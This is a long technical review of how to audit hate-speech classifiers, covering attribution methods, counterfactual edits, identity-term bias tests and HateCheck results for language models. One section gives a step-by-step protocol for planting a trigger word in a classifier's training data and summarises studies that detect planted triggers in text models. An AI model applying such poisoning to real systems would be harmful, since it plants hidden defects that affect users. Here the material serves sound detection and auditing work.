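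Results from other recent tests are mixed. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) reports that its own method found 89% of planted trigger words in film reviews, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours the new method because it explained a classifier that combines many votes, whereas the Shapley values explained only the single underlying model. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted a line beginning "Site:" in the text given to classifiers that use both text and images. Its method flagged 73.8% of the predictions that depended on the line, with no false alarms. A looser threshold flagged 81.0% of them, but also 4.4% of clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. The evaluation pools held only 10 to 15 inputs per group, so the absence of false alarms at the stricter threshold is weak evidence.

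*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored features inside a model instead of words. It edited 100 pairs of texts and checked whether SHAP picked out the features that the edit had changed. The AUC was 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52, close to guessing, when it removed something. A scoring method that finds an inserted cue may therefore not find other kinds of change.

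Many papers use an easier test, in which they mask the words that a method ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy or confidence falls. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that several established methods did reasonably well on Llama-3.1-8B when the answer was in one short span of text. All the competing methods got much worse on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. Hate without slurs is likely to pose the same difficulty.

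A good result on a masking test can be misleading. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method's score may improve simply because the altered text retains more information. On HateXplain, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the words chosen by integrated gradients greatly reduced accuracy because the method picked out explicit toxic terms, but it missed the context that made other posts hateful. Slurs are the indicators people were most likely to find anyway, although this result might satisfy an auditor looking for them.

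### Planting a word in a bootstrapped classifier

Bastings and colleagues started from human-labelled data, so the protocol needs some changes for a classifier that labels its own training texts. Here is one way to adapt it:

1. Choose a neutral word that is rare in the collection, such as "marzipan", and remove the posts that already contain it.
2. Insert it into some of the seed-matched posts before the first round, and into a few of the random posts that count as harmless, since real group names occur in both.
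3. Insert it into 1,000 random posts in the unlabelled pool.
4. Run the whole loop, then run it again on the same posts without the planted word.
5. Add "marzipan" to harmless test posts that neither loop has used, and see how much each classifier's hate score rises.
6. Apply the scoring method to posts with the word and see where it ranks.

The election system's first round used about 97,500 tweets, so planting the word in about 300 of the seed-matched tweets would match the 0.3% rate that misled GPT-2.

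Step 5 replaces the near-100% accuracy check. The planted posts still contain the seed, so the classifier could predict their labels from the seed without using "marzipan". This makes the test realistic, because group names also appear beside seeds, but the auditor can't assume that the classifier learned the word. If the first classifier's score rises and the second's does not, the first classifier has learned "marzipan".

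| Does the planted word raise the hate score? | Does the method rank it near the top? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The method can find a cue of this kind and strength |
| Yes | No | The method misses such cues, so a clean list means little |
| No | Yes | The method raises false alarms |
| No | No | The classifier did not learn the cue, so the test is uninformative |

In the last case, the auditor should plant the word in more posts, or delete the seed from the planted ones, and train again.

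Step 3 adds a measurement to the original protocol. Suppose the loop labels 120 of the 1,000 pool posts hateful when they contain "marzipan", but only 10 when they do not. The loop has then spread the cue to about 110 posts unrelated to the seeds. Counting these posts after every round would show how fast the drift happens.

A method that finds "marzipan" in 300 posts may still miss a group name that appears in only 30. The test is therefore worth repeating with fewer posts and with several words, including one that BERT splits into pieces, since it splits many names of small communities. The classifier trained with the planted word has a deliberate defect, so nobody should deploy it, and the list of real indicators should come from the classifier trained without that word.

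### When nobody knows what to look for

In all these tests, the researchers look up the rank of a token they chose themselves, but an auditor with a real classifier has to notice a suspicious word among hundreds. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that this difference is decisive.

They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some versions, they gave one class an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue switched more than 85% of other images to that class, and as clean if it switched less than 10%. They then compared heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that a scoring method scores as important.

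When the researchers knew about the tag and showed the faulty model images containing it, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The more worrying result is that the heatmaps often highlighted the tag in clean models too. These figures show how closely the heatmaps from a simple gradient method resembled one that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match:

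| Images | Faulty model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On the dog photographs, the heatmaps gave slightly stronger evidence against the clean model than against the faulty one, so anyone who relied on them alone could have rejected the clean model.

A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, found something similar. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median for the faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious cues. The heatmaps made people a little more cautious, but participants typically still did not reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for people who had received the warning and used a method that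 tests for a named concept.

### The reply, and whether it helps an auditor

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity between heatmaps. In a simple test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues' figures are also hard to interpret for another reason. For images without the tag, most methods gave heatmaps from faulty and clean models a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. They call this weak similarity, so the heatmaps did change when the model was faulty, but people may have been unable to tell what the change meant.

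Cardozo and colleagues tested whether a machine could detect faulty models from their explanations. For each artificial cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes. A second classifier was then trained to identify whether an explanation came from a faulty or a clean model. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from models not used in its training, and guessing would score 0.5. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. On the second set, accuracy stayed above 0.98 even for images that did not contain the cue and came from unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing wrong.

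This shows that the explanations contain information about the fault, but it does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown cue, because the second classifier was trained on 70 faulty models with the same cue it was meant to detect. A more relevant test would train it on some cues and test it on a different one. The two papers are therefore compatible, but Adebayo and colleagues have the stronger case on the practical question of whether an auditor can find an unknown cue.

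Their results apply only partly to words, because a word stays the same from post to post while a pixel shows different things in different photographs. An auditor can therefore average each word's scores over thousands of posts and read the results as a ranked list. Most people who see "mosque" near the top of a list of hate indicators will know something is wrong, but they are less likely to recognise the name of a small community or a new code word. The graduate students who searched for planted words in film reviews were wrong more than half the time, even with their best tool.

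The blurred background also has equivalents in text, such as post length, dialect and writing style, which a list of words cannot show directly. False alarms can occur in text too, and the planted-word test can measure them with little extra work because it already requires a clean classifier. If a method ranks "marzipan" near the top for the clean classifier as well, a high rank from that method is not evidence that a classifier relies on a word.

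Some evidence suggests that pooled word scores can reveal cues nobody has named. Ebert and colleagues grouped film reviews by their highest-scoring words, using the gradient norm and BERT. In one group, 98% of the reviews stated a rating such as "4/10", but the group included only half of all the reviews that did. In the Wikipedia comments, the same approach found a set of automatically generated comments beginning "redirect talk:", a phrase that BERT apparently used as a sign that a comment was harmless. Counting had missed that cue because neither word was strongly associated with the label by itself.

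They also compared lists of words by inserting each word into 10,000 harmless comments. The ten words with the highest pooled scores raised the predicted probability of toxicity by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.31 for ten words chosen by PMI and 0.06 for a ready-made list of 13 identity terms. An auditor who checked only the identity terms would have missed most of what this classifier was sensitive to, although one of those terms could have had a larger effect than the 0.06 average.

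Other methods search for candidate shortcuts automatically, so nobody has to notice or guess them first. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) collects every frequent phrase that goes with a particular prediction, puts each one into neutral contexts and keeps those that still produce the prediction. On one reading-comprehension dataset, it found all the shortcuts the researchers had planted. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose candidates, then tests them by editing texts. Someone still has to decide which of the confirmed cues are bad.

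## Editing texts to test whether the classifier depends on a cue

A high attribution score for "mosque" suggests that the classifier depends on the word. To test this, an auditor takes posts that contain the word, makes a counterfactual edit to each, and compares the classifier's scores before and after.

The auditor has to decide in advance whether the edit should change the true label. "The mosque opens at nine" stays harmless if "library" replaces "mosque", so a large change in its score is an error. "I hate Muslims" stops being hate speech if it becomes "I hate surprises", so a large drop in its score is correct.

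### What each kind of edit can break

| Edit | "The mosque opens at nine" becomes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | The opens at nine | The grammar breaks |
| Masking | The [blank] opens at nine | The classifier may never have learned what a blank means |
| Paraphrasing | You can get in there from nine | Tone and wording change along with the cue |
| Swapping | The library opens at nine | The new word has its own effect, or changes the true label |

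Deleting words can leave fragments, and the classifier's scores for fragments are unreliable. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". Masking words is a little better for BERT, which was pretrained on text with masked words. But *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) points out that the text used to fine-tune BERT to classify hate has no masks. Many other models have no mask token.

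Replacing a word with another keeps the sentence fluent, but the new word has to be chosen somehow. BERT is poorly suited to this because it predicts a hidden word correctly about half the time, so it often puts the original back.

Mihaila and colleagues object to free paraphrasing because it changes syntax, vocabulary and tone together, so nobody can tell which change affected the score. In their method, a language model fills in only the chosen positions and keeps every other word. On 50 posts from HateXplain, its explanations matched the words that people had marked as hateful better than those of four other methods, with an AUC 87% higher than LIME's. This is evidence that the explanations look sensible to people, but only weak evidence that they expose bad cues, because the test used only correctly classified posts and left out harmless ones.

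### When a language model does the rewriting

Some cues, such as length or an angry tone, can't be removed by changing one word, so the auditor needs to rewrite the text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how much rewriting can distort a measurement. They studied reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. When they asked GPT-4o to change only one property of a text, it also corrected typos.

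In one example, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole increase had come from fixing the typos. Comparing only the original and the first rewrite would have suggested that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

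Reber and colleagues therefore compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite:

effect of the cue = score(rewritten twice, cue back in) − score(rewritten once, cue removed).

GPT-4o has rewritten both versions, so its incidental changes should cancel out. This provably works on average if the incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the cue. The method looks well suited to a word like "mosque". It is riskier for slurs, because a model may soften the whole post when it removes a slur and may refuse to put one back.

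A language model's edits may also fail to change a post's label when they should. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, used three models to try to turn hateful posts into harmless ones and the reverse, with as few changes as possible. Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the edited posts without seeing the originals, and 70% still had their old label. ChatGPT did best, but 42% of its edits kept the old label, and it changed 14.5 words or word fragments on average, compared with 6.7 for people.

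Those models are old, but newer ones also have trouble making small edits. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked newer models to edit descriptions of people so that the model's own prediction of their income would change. The prediction changed for 97% of the edits when the models could change as much as they liked, but for only 36% when the edits had to be minimal. Income data are very different from posts, so these figures don't carry over, but an auditor should still have people label a sample of the edited posts.

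### A paired test with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor finds eight harmless posts containing "mosque" and replaces the word with another building that fits. These are the classifier's probabilities of hate:

| Post | With "mosque" | Edited | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
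| 6 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The mean fall is 0.25. The falls have a standard deviation of 0.176, so the standard error of the mean is 0.176 ÷ √8 = 0.062. With eight pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side of the mean, from 0.10 to 0.40.

The interval excludes zero, so the classifier seems to depend on "mosque" in posts like these. The effect also matters in practice, because with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags four of the eight original posts and none of the edited ones.

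The auditor should also edit an unrelated word in the same posts, for example by changing "nine" to "ten". If this edit lowers the score by 0.05 on average, only about 0.20 of the fall is due to "mosque". It also helps to try several replacements for "mosque", because "library" may itself lower the score. The scores of posts 6 and 8 hardly changed, and reading those posts might show in which contexts the cue has little effect.

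As with attribution scores, the calculation should use log-odds when the posts contain slurs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The paired test above removes a word and checks whether the score falls. Balkır and colleagues argue that an auditor should also keep the word and change everything else. They define two quantities for texts similar to the one under study:

necessity = P(replacing the word makes the verdict "not hateful", given that the text contains the word and the verdict is "hateful")

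sufficiency = P(inserting the word makes the verdict "hateful", given that the text lacks the word and the verdict is "not hateful").

Their example is "I hate women". For a good hate-speech classifier, "women" should have fairly high necessity, because replacing it with "oranges" gives a sentence that is not hate speech. The word should have low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

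The distinction between necessary and sufficient cues matters for weak supervision because a removal test can miss the kind of cue that a seed rule tends to create. In the invented post "Muslim SLURs ruin this town", blanking out "Muslim" barely lowered the score, so the word was not necessary. But when the slur was removed instead, "Muslim" was enough to get the post flagged.

Balkır and colleagues estimate a word's necessity and sufficiency by blanking out random sets of words and having a version of GPT-2 fill the gaps. They estimate necessity from edits that replace the word, and sufficiency from edits that keep it but replace other words, with about 100 edits of each type per word. Edits that change few words count more toward necessity, and edits that leave few of the original words count more toward sufficiency.

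They trained GPT-2 only on posts labelled harmless. Otherwise it might fill the gaps in a text containing "Muslims" with abuse, and the classifier would be right to flag the result. The same precaution would help with SOC, whose language model can put slurs back beside a group name.

In their main experiment, Balkır and colleagues tested six BERT classifiers, one for hate speech and one for abuse in general from each of three datasets (two from Twitter and one from Reddit). For each classifier, they measured the sufficiency of "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful test sentences, then counted how many of 45 neutral or friendly sentences about each group it flagged.

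| Dataset and label | "women": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta's tweets, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta's tweets, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson's tweets, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson's tweets, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen's Reddit posts, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
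| Vidgen's Reddit posts, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Across the 12 pairs of figures, sufficiency and the false positive rate have a correlation of 0.95. Necessity would not have revealed the false positive problem. For the hate classifier trained on Founta's tweets, necessity was 0.82 for "women" and 0.89 for "Muslims", although the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims.

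Ordinary attribution scores also did worse than sufficiency. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same score in the abuse classifiers trained on Founta's and Davidson's tweets (0.39 and 0.37), although the first flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the second flagged 22%. LIME scored the word at about zero in a classifier that flagged 78% of them.

Low necessity for a group name suggests a different fault, namely that the classifier ignores who or what the post attacks. The abuse classifier trained on Founta's tweets had the lowest necessity for both names, and it flagged 37% of the complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The hate classifier trained on Reddit posts had the highest necessity and flagged none of these complaints.

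Masking is a reasonable shortcut for estimating sufficiency. When Balkır and colleagues left the blanks unfilled, sufficiency scores hardly changed, but necessity scores fell in every case, at most from 0.54 to 0.19. The classifier may still treat a blank after "I hate" as a target. They suggest masking as a quick screen before the slower edits.

The evidence comes from short template sentences about two groups, with one training run per classifier. Sufficiency is also sensitive to the choice of context, as *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) shows for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In this task, many shared words between the two sentences are a known bad cue. On pairs with this cue where the second sentence does not follow, the model was right 56% of the time in one test set and 94% in another. The harder set also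 used constructions that were rare in the training data, so the cue was not the only difference. An auditor should therefore measure sufficiency in real harmless posts as well as in templates.

### How UNMASK finds and tests cues

UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the edits and also the search for cues to test. Its main test on abusive language used CivilComments, a collection of comments from news websites that people rated for toxicity, with about 269,000 for training. The process has six steps:

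1. GPT-4o reads a sample of 5,000 comments in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern might be true if a comment contains "idiot" or "stupid". This step produced 1,695 candidates.
2. A program removes duplicates, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code does what its description says. This left 223 patterns.
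3. Fisher's exact test looks for an association with the label in 70% of the sample, and again in the other 30%. A pattern must pass both times, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The ten with the best combined scores for strength, coverage and precision go forward.
4. A screen examines comments in which cue and label disagree, meaning that the cue is present but people called the comment non-toxic. The cue goes forward if the classifier calls these comments toxic more often than it does comments without the cue.
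5. GPT-4o edits comments to remove the cue while keeping the label. The code from step 1 confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the edited text without seeing the label it should have. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
6. The classifier scores both versions. A cue counts as used if the mean probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired test gives p < 0.01.

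Fisher's test calculates exact probabilities, so it avoids the error that let "vermine" pass the z-test. Step 3 also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted patterns. It is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and suits a search whose results will be tested further.

Step 4 can't replace the edits, because harmless comments that mention a religion may differ from other harmless comments in many ways. They may be angrier, for example.

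The final test can also miss real effects. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.0) failed it for both BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. This failure should count as undecided because the pattern had only 27 usable pairs. Its mean shift of 7.4 points was nearly as large as the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as a sign that a strong association in the data need not mean the model uses the cue, which is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it.

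### The ten cues in CivilComments

All ten cues passed for both models. These are the mean changes in the probability of "toxic", in percentage points, after GPT-4o removed the cue:

| Cue | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms about racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
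| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

The search is good at finding identity terms without a list. The cues it found cover six of the eight identities recorded in CivilComments, whereas the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none. But the search missed "male" and "female", so an auditor should still test a fixed list of identity terms. It also can't find cues that can't be written as a line of code, such as dialect or topic.

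Ravuru and Srivastava then used the cues to repair the classifiers by retraining the last layer on comments in which each cue was equally common in toxic and non-toxic examples. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities. The lowest of the 16 accuracies rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Another team's earlier repair, which relied on hand-made identity labels, reached 70.1%.

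The automatic cues worked about as well as hand-made labels, even though the method needs no identity labels. But the repair doesn't confirm the size of each cue's effect.

### How much of each shift belongs to the cue

When a comment contained several of the ten cues, GPT-4o usually removed them together, and each one got credit for the whole shift. Here is an invented comment with two cues:

| Version | Probability of "toxic" |
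|---|---|
| Contains "black" and "idiot" | 0.90 |
| "black" removed | 0.80 |
| "idiot" removed | 0.35 |
| Both removed | 0.30 |

Removing the words separately gives effects of 10 points for "black" and 55 for "idiot". Removing them together gives 60 points, all of which is attributed to each word. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the shifts they report are upper limits on each cue's own effect. This is correct as long as the other removed cues also raise the score.

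The inflation could be large because four of the ten conditions include "black" and "white" among their search words, so one comment can trigger all four. BERT's shifts under these four conditions are similar, between 46 and 52 points, and may partly repeat the same measurement.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test on BERT that removed one cue and kept the others. Nine of the ten cues passed, and interjections failed (p = 0.068). This is the best evidence that BERT reacts to group names in their own right. But they don't report the sizes of these single-cue effects, and a cue could presumably pass with a shift of just over 3 points. The table therefore doesn't show that a religious word adds 43 points to a comment's score.

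### Whether the edits removed the toxicity too

If an edit makes a comment less toxic, the comment's score should fall, so a lower score does not by itself show that the classifier depends on the removed cue. This is a serious problem for derogatory terms, because the instructions to GPT-4o forbid replacing a removed word with a synonym. Under that rule, it is hard to remove "idiot" from "You are an idiot" and still have an insult.

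Ravuru and Srivastava had one person check 50 of the edited comments, five for each cue, and 49 had kept their label. This suggests that the edits as a whole rarely changed the label, but five comments are too few to judge the edits for any one cue. Even if all five edits for derogatory terms kept the label, the true failure rate for that cue could be as high as 45%. A comment can also keep the label "toxic" while becoming much milder.

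Ravuru and Srivastava's results on film reviews add to the doubt. The search found sentiment words such as "terrible" and "excellent", but removing them changed the predictions by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 cues tested passed. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to the words expressing the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect. But "idiot" expresses toxicity in the same way, and removing it produced the largest shift. Either BERT depends on insults far more than on sentiment words, or many of the edits to insulting comments removed some of the toxicity. Asking several people to rate the toxicity of the original and edited comments on a scale would settle this.

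### Why "spurious" is still a human judgment

Even a perfect edit shows only that the classifier uses a cue, not that the cue is spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava call all ten cues spurious, but toxicity includes rudeness, and calling someone an idiot is rude, so that cue is relevant to the label.

People who label toxic comments tend to agree that particular words make a comment toxic. Of the 7,939 posts from the same source that *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes, only 485 (6%) had no words marked as toxic. So "idiot" is sound evidence of toxicity, though not of hate speech.

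Part of the disagreement is about the word "spurious", which researchers often use without a formal definition, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) observes. Joshi and colleagues propose calling a cue spurious if it is not sufficient for the true label. They separate irrelevant cues that a model should ignore, such as a director's name in a film review, from necessary cues that it has to use together with their context, such as "not".

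Their definition concerns the true label, while Balkır and colleagues measure the classifier's verdict, so an auditor can compare the two. For a hate-speech classifier, the comparison might look like this:

| Cue | What the true label requires | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtag used to collect the data | Neither necessary nor sufficient | Removing or adding it changes the verdict |
| "Muslims" in "I hate Muslims" | Necessary but not sufficient | The name alone triggers a flag, or the verdict stays the same for "I hate surprises" |
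| Slur | Often sufficient, but not in a quotation or report | The classifier flags a post that describes the abuse |

UNMASK's edits only remove cues, so they test whether a cue is necessary for the classifier's prediction. A large fall in the hate score after removing "Muslims" from a hateful comment may be correct. The auditor has to edit harmless posts to find out whether the classifier treats the name as hateful in itself.

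## Testing how identity terms change the verdict

A classifier that misuses identity terms can flag harmless posts because they name a group, which silences people who belong to that group or write about it. It can also miss attacks on a group, which leaves the same people unprotected.

Bootstrapping makes both likely. A group name that often occurs beside a seed slur becomes a hate indicator, as "Muslim" did in the six invented posts. If the seed list has no slur for a group, most attacks on that group can enter the first round only through the random sample treated as harmless, so the classifier may learn to ignore them.

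Measuring only false positives, or only missed hate, can mislead an auditor. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a simple rule that flags any text containing a word from a multilingual list of offensive terms. In Arabic, the rule missed every hateful test sentence that had no slurs, profanity or open insults. In English, it caught 39% of such sentences, largely because they contained words like "gay" and "black". Those words also caused false positives, so deleting them from the list would reduce false positives but increase missed hate. An auditor who measured only false positives could conclude that the rule works well for Arabic speakers, because it flagged only 4.3% of harmless Arabic sentences, compared with 52.7% in English.

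### The first template tests

The standard way to test identity terms comes from Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Their classifier, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, a PMI of 2.6 bits between the word and the toxic label. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. People had labelled all of these comments, so the association did not come from a seed rule.

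To measure the problem, the team wrote sentences with a blank, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", and filled it with each of 51 identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same sentences, any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. Real comments would not isolate this effect, since comments about different groups also differ in topic and tone.

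Dixon and colleagues summarised the differences by adding up the absolute difference between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate for all 51 terms. The total for the original classifier was 74.13, which is hard to interpret because 51 differences between rates can't add up to more than 51 unless the rates are percentages or the total covers several classifiers. The average difference is 1.5 percentage points if the rates are percentages, or 14.5 if the total covers the ten training runs. The paper doesn't specify which, and listing the rate for each term would have avoided the ambiguity.

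AUC can hide the problem completely when it is calculated separately for each group. In an invented example, a classifier gives higher scores to all comments about short people, toxic or not. Its AUC is 0.93 for each group of comments, about tall, average and short people, because it still ranks the comments within each group well. When the groups are combined, the AUC falls to 0.79.

### False positive gaps and individual unfairness

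The simplest group measure is the false positive gap:

gap for group g = false positive rate for g − average false positive rate for the other groups.

Individual unfairness instead compares versions of the same text. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, define it as

individual unfairness of a text = |score of the text − average score with each other group's name swapped in|,

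and average it over many texts. Here are invented probabilities of hate for four harmless posts that originally said "Muslim":

| Post | Muslim | Christian | Jewish | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The [group] family next door is moving | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Our [group] students want a quiet room | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| The mayor met [group] leaders on Monday | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
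| A new [group] charity shop opens today | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags two of the four "Muslim" versions and none of the others, so the false positive gap is 50 percentage points. The mean individual unfairness is 0.275.

The two measures can disagree. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false positive gap but leaves individual unfairness at 0.275. A classifier can also have low individual unfairness and a large gap between groups, because real posts about different groups differ in more than the group's name. When Wang and colleagues swapped the religion in comments from the Civil Comments dataset, a BERT classifier's probabilities changed by only 1.3 points on average. Yet its rates of missed toxic comments for Christians, Muslims and Jews differed widely, with distances from their average adding up to 31 points.

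Swapping groups also misses bias that the groups share. If a classifier treats every religion's name as equally hateful, swapping one for another leaves both measures at zero. The auditor should also try a neutral word, such as "local" in place of "Muslim". This may matter in practice, since Ravuru and Srivastava found that removing religious words lowered BERT's toxicity scores by up to 43 points on comments from the same source. The two experiments edited different comments, but much of the effect could be common to all religions.

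Swapping any term for another normally changes the score somewhat. In an example from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. Swapping unrelated names, such as those of cities, shows how large this normal variation is.

### HateCheck

Dixon's templates cover only a few kinds of sentence. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues built a broader test, *HateCheck* (2020), from a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. It has 3,728 short English texts in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Eighteen groups contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and misspelled abuse. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, including neutral statements about a group, reclaimed slurs and posts that quote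 hate to condemn it.

Most of the texts in HateCheck come from templates, each filled in with the name of one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five people labelled every text, and Röttger and colleagues removed any text if fewer than four of the five agreed with its intended label.

They tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial systems:

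| Classifier | Neutral statements about a group: correct | All hateful texts: correct |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Davidson's tweets | 20.6% | 75.5% |
| BERT trained on Founta's tweets | 58.7% | 65.5% |
| Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | 84.1% | 89.5% |
| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 100% | 9.0% |

SiftNinja classifies every neutral statement correctly only because it flags almost nothing. The BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets flags four in five neutral statements.

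The same classifier was right on only 34.9% of the template texts about women, but on 69% to 74% of those about each other group. These figures combine missed attacks and false positives, but the low score for women must come mostly from missed attacks. Each group has 421 template texts, 325 of them hateful. The classifier got 147 right for women, so it caught at most 45% of the attacks on them. For every other group it must have caught at least 60%, even if it made no mistakes on the harmless texts. Balkır and colleagues found that a similar classifier flagged only 2% of harmless sentences about women. Women would look like the best-treated group on a test that measured only false positives.

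### Current language models still miss hatred of women

Language models do much better on HateCheck, but some still treat women differently. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four models in September 2026 to label every text and give a short reason. For the comparison between groups, they used only the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups. Their main measure is

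excess error for group g = average over templates of (error for g − average error for the other six groups),

where an error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0. They calculated it separately for hateful and harmless templates.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) | Hateful templates where the label depends on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 6.2% |
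| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0.9% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful texts and the accuracy on harmless ones, doesn't reveal the gap between groups. The model with the lowest balanced accuracy has the smallest gap. Hy4's miss rate is 8.3 points higher for attacks on women than for attacks on the average other group, which amounts to 27 more misses over 325 hateful templates. HateCheck has 2,563 hateful texts in total, so those 27 misses lower balanced accuracy by only about half a point.

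Many of the missed attacks were obvious. Hy4 labelled "Women are just so sickening" as not hateful, but labelled the same sentence hateful when it was about any of the other six groups. Its miss rate for attacks on immigrants was also 2.9 points above average.

The models' stated reasons often differed between versions of the same sentence. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but described the trans version as "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group". Wang and Song counted the templates where a model denied that the missed version targeted a group, or called it personal, but cited protected status when explaining a version it labelled correctly. They found this contrast in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4 and 9 of 16 for DeepSeek.

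HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic. Adding it to the prompt didn't close the gap, which fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. The intervals for these changes include zero, but DeepSeek's also includes a fall of 4.1 points, which would remove almost the whole gap. Wang and Song's conclusion that the definition left the gap unchanged is therefore too strong.

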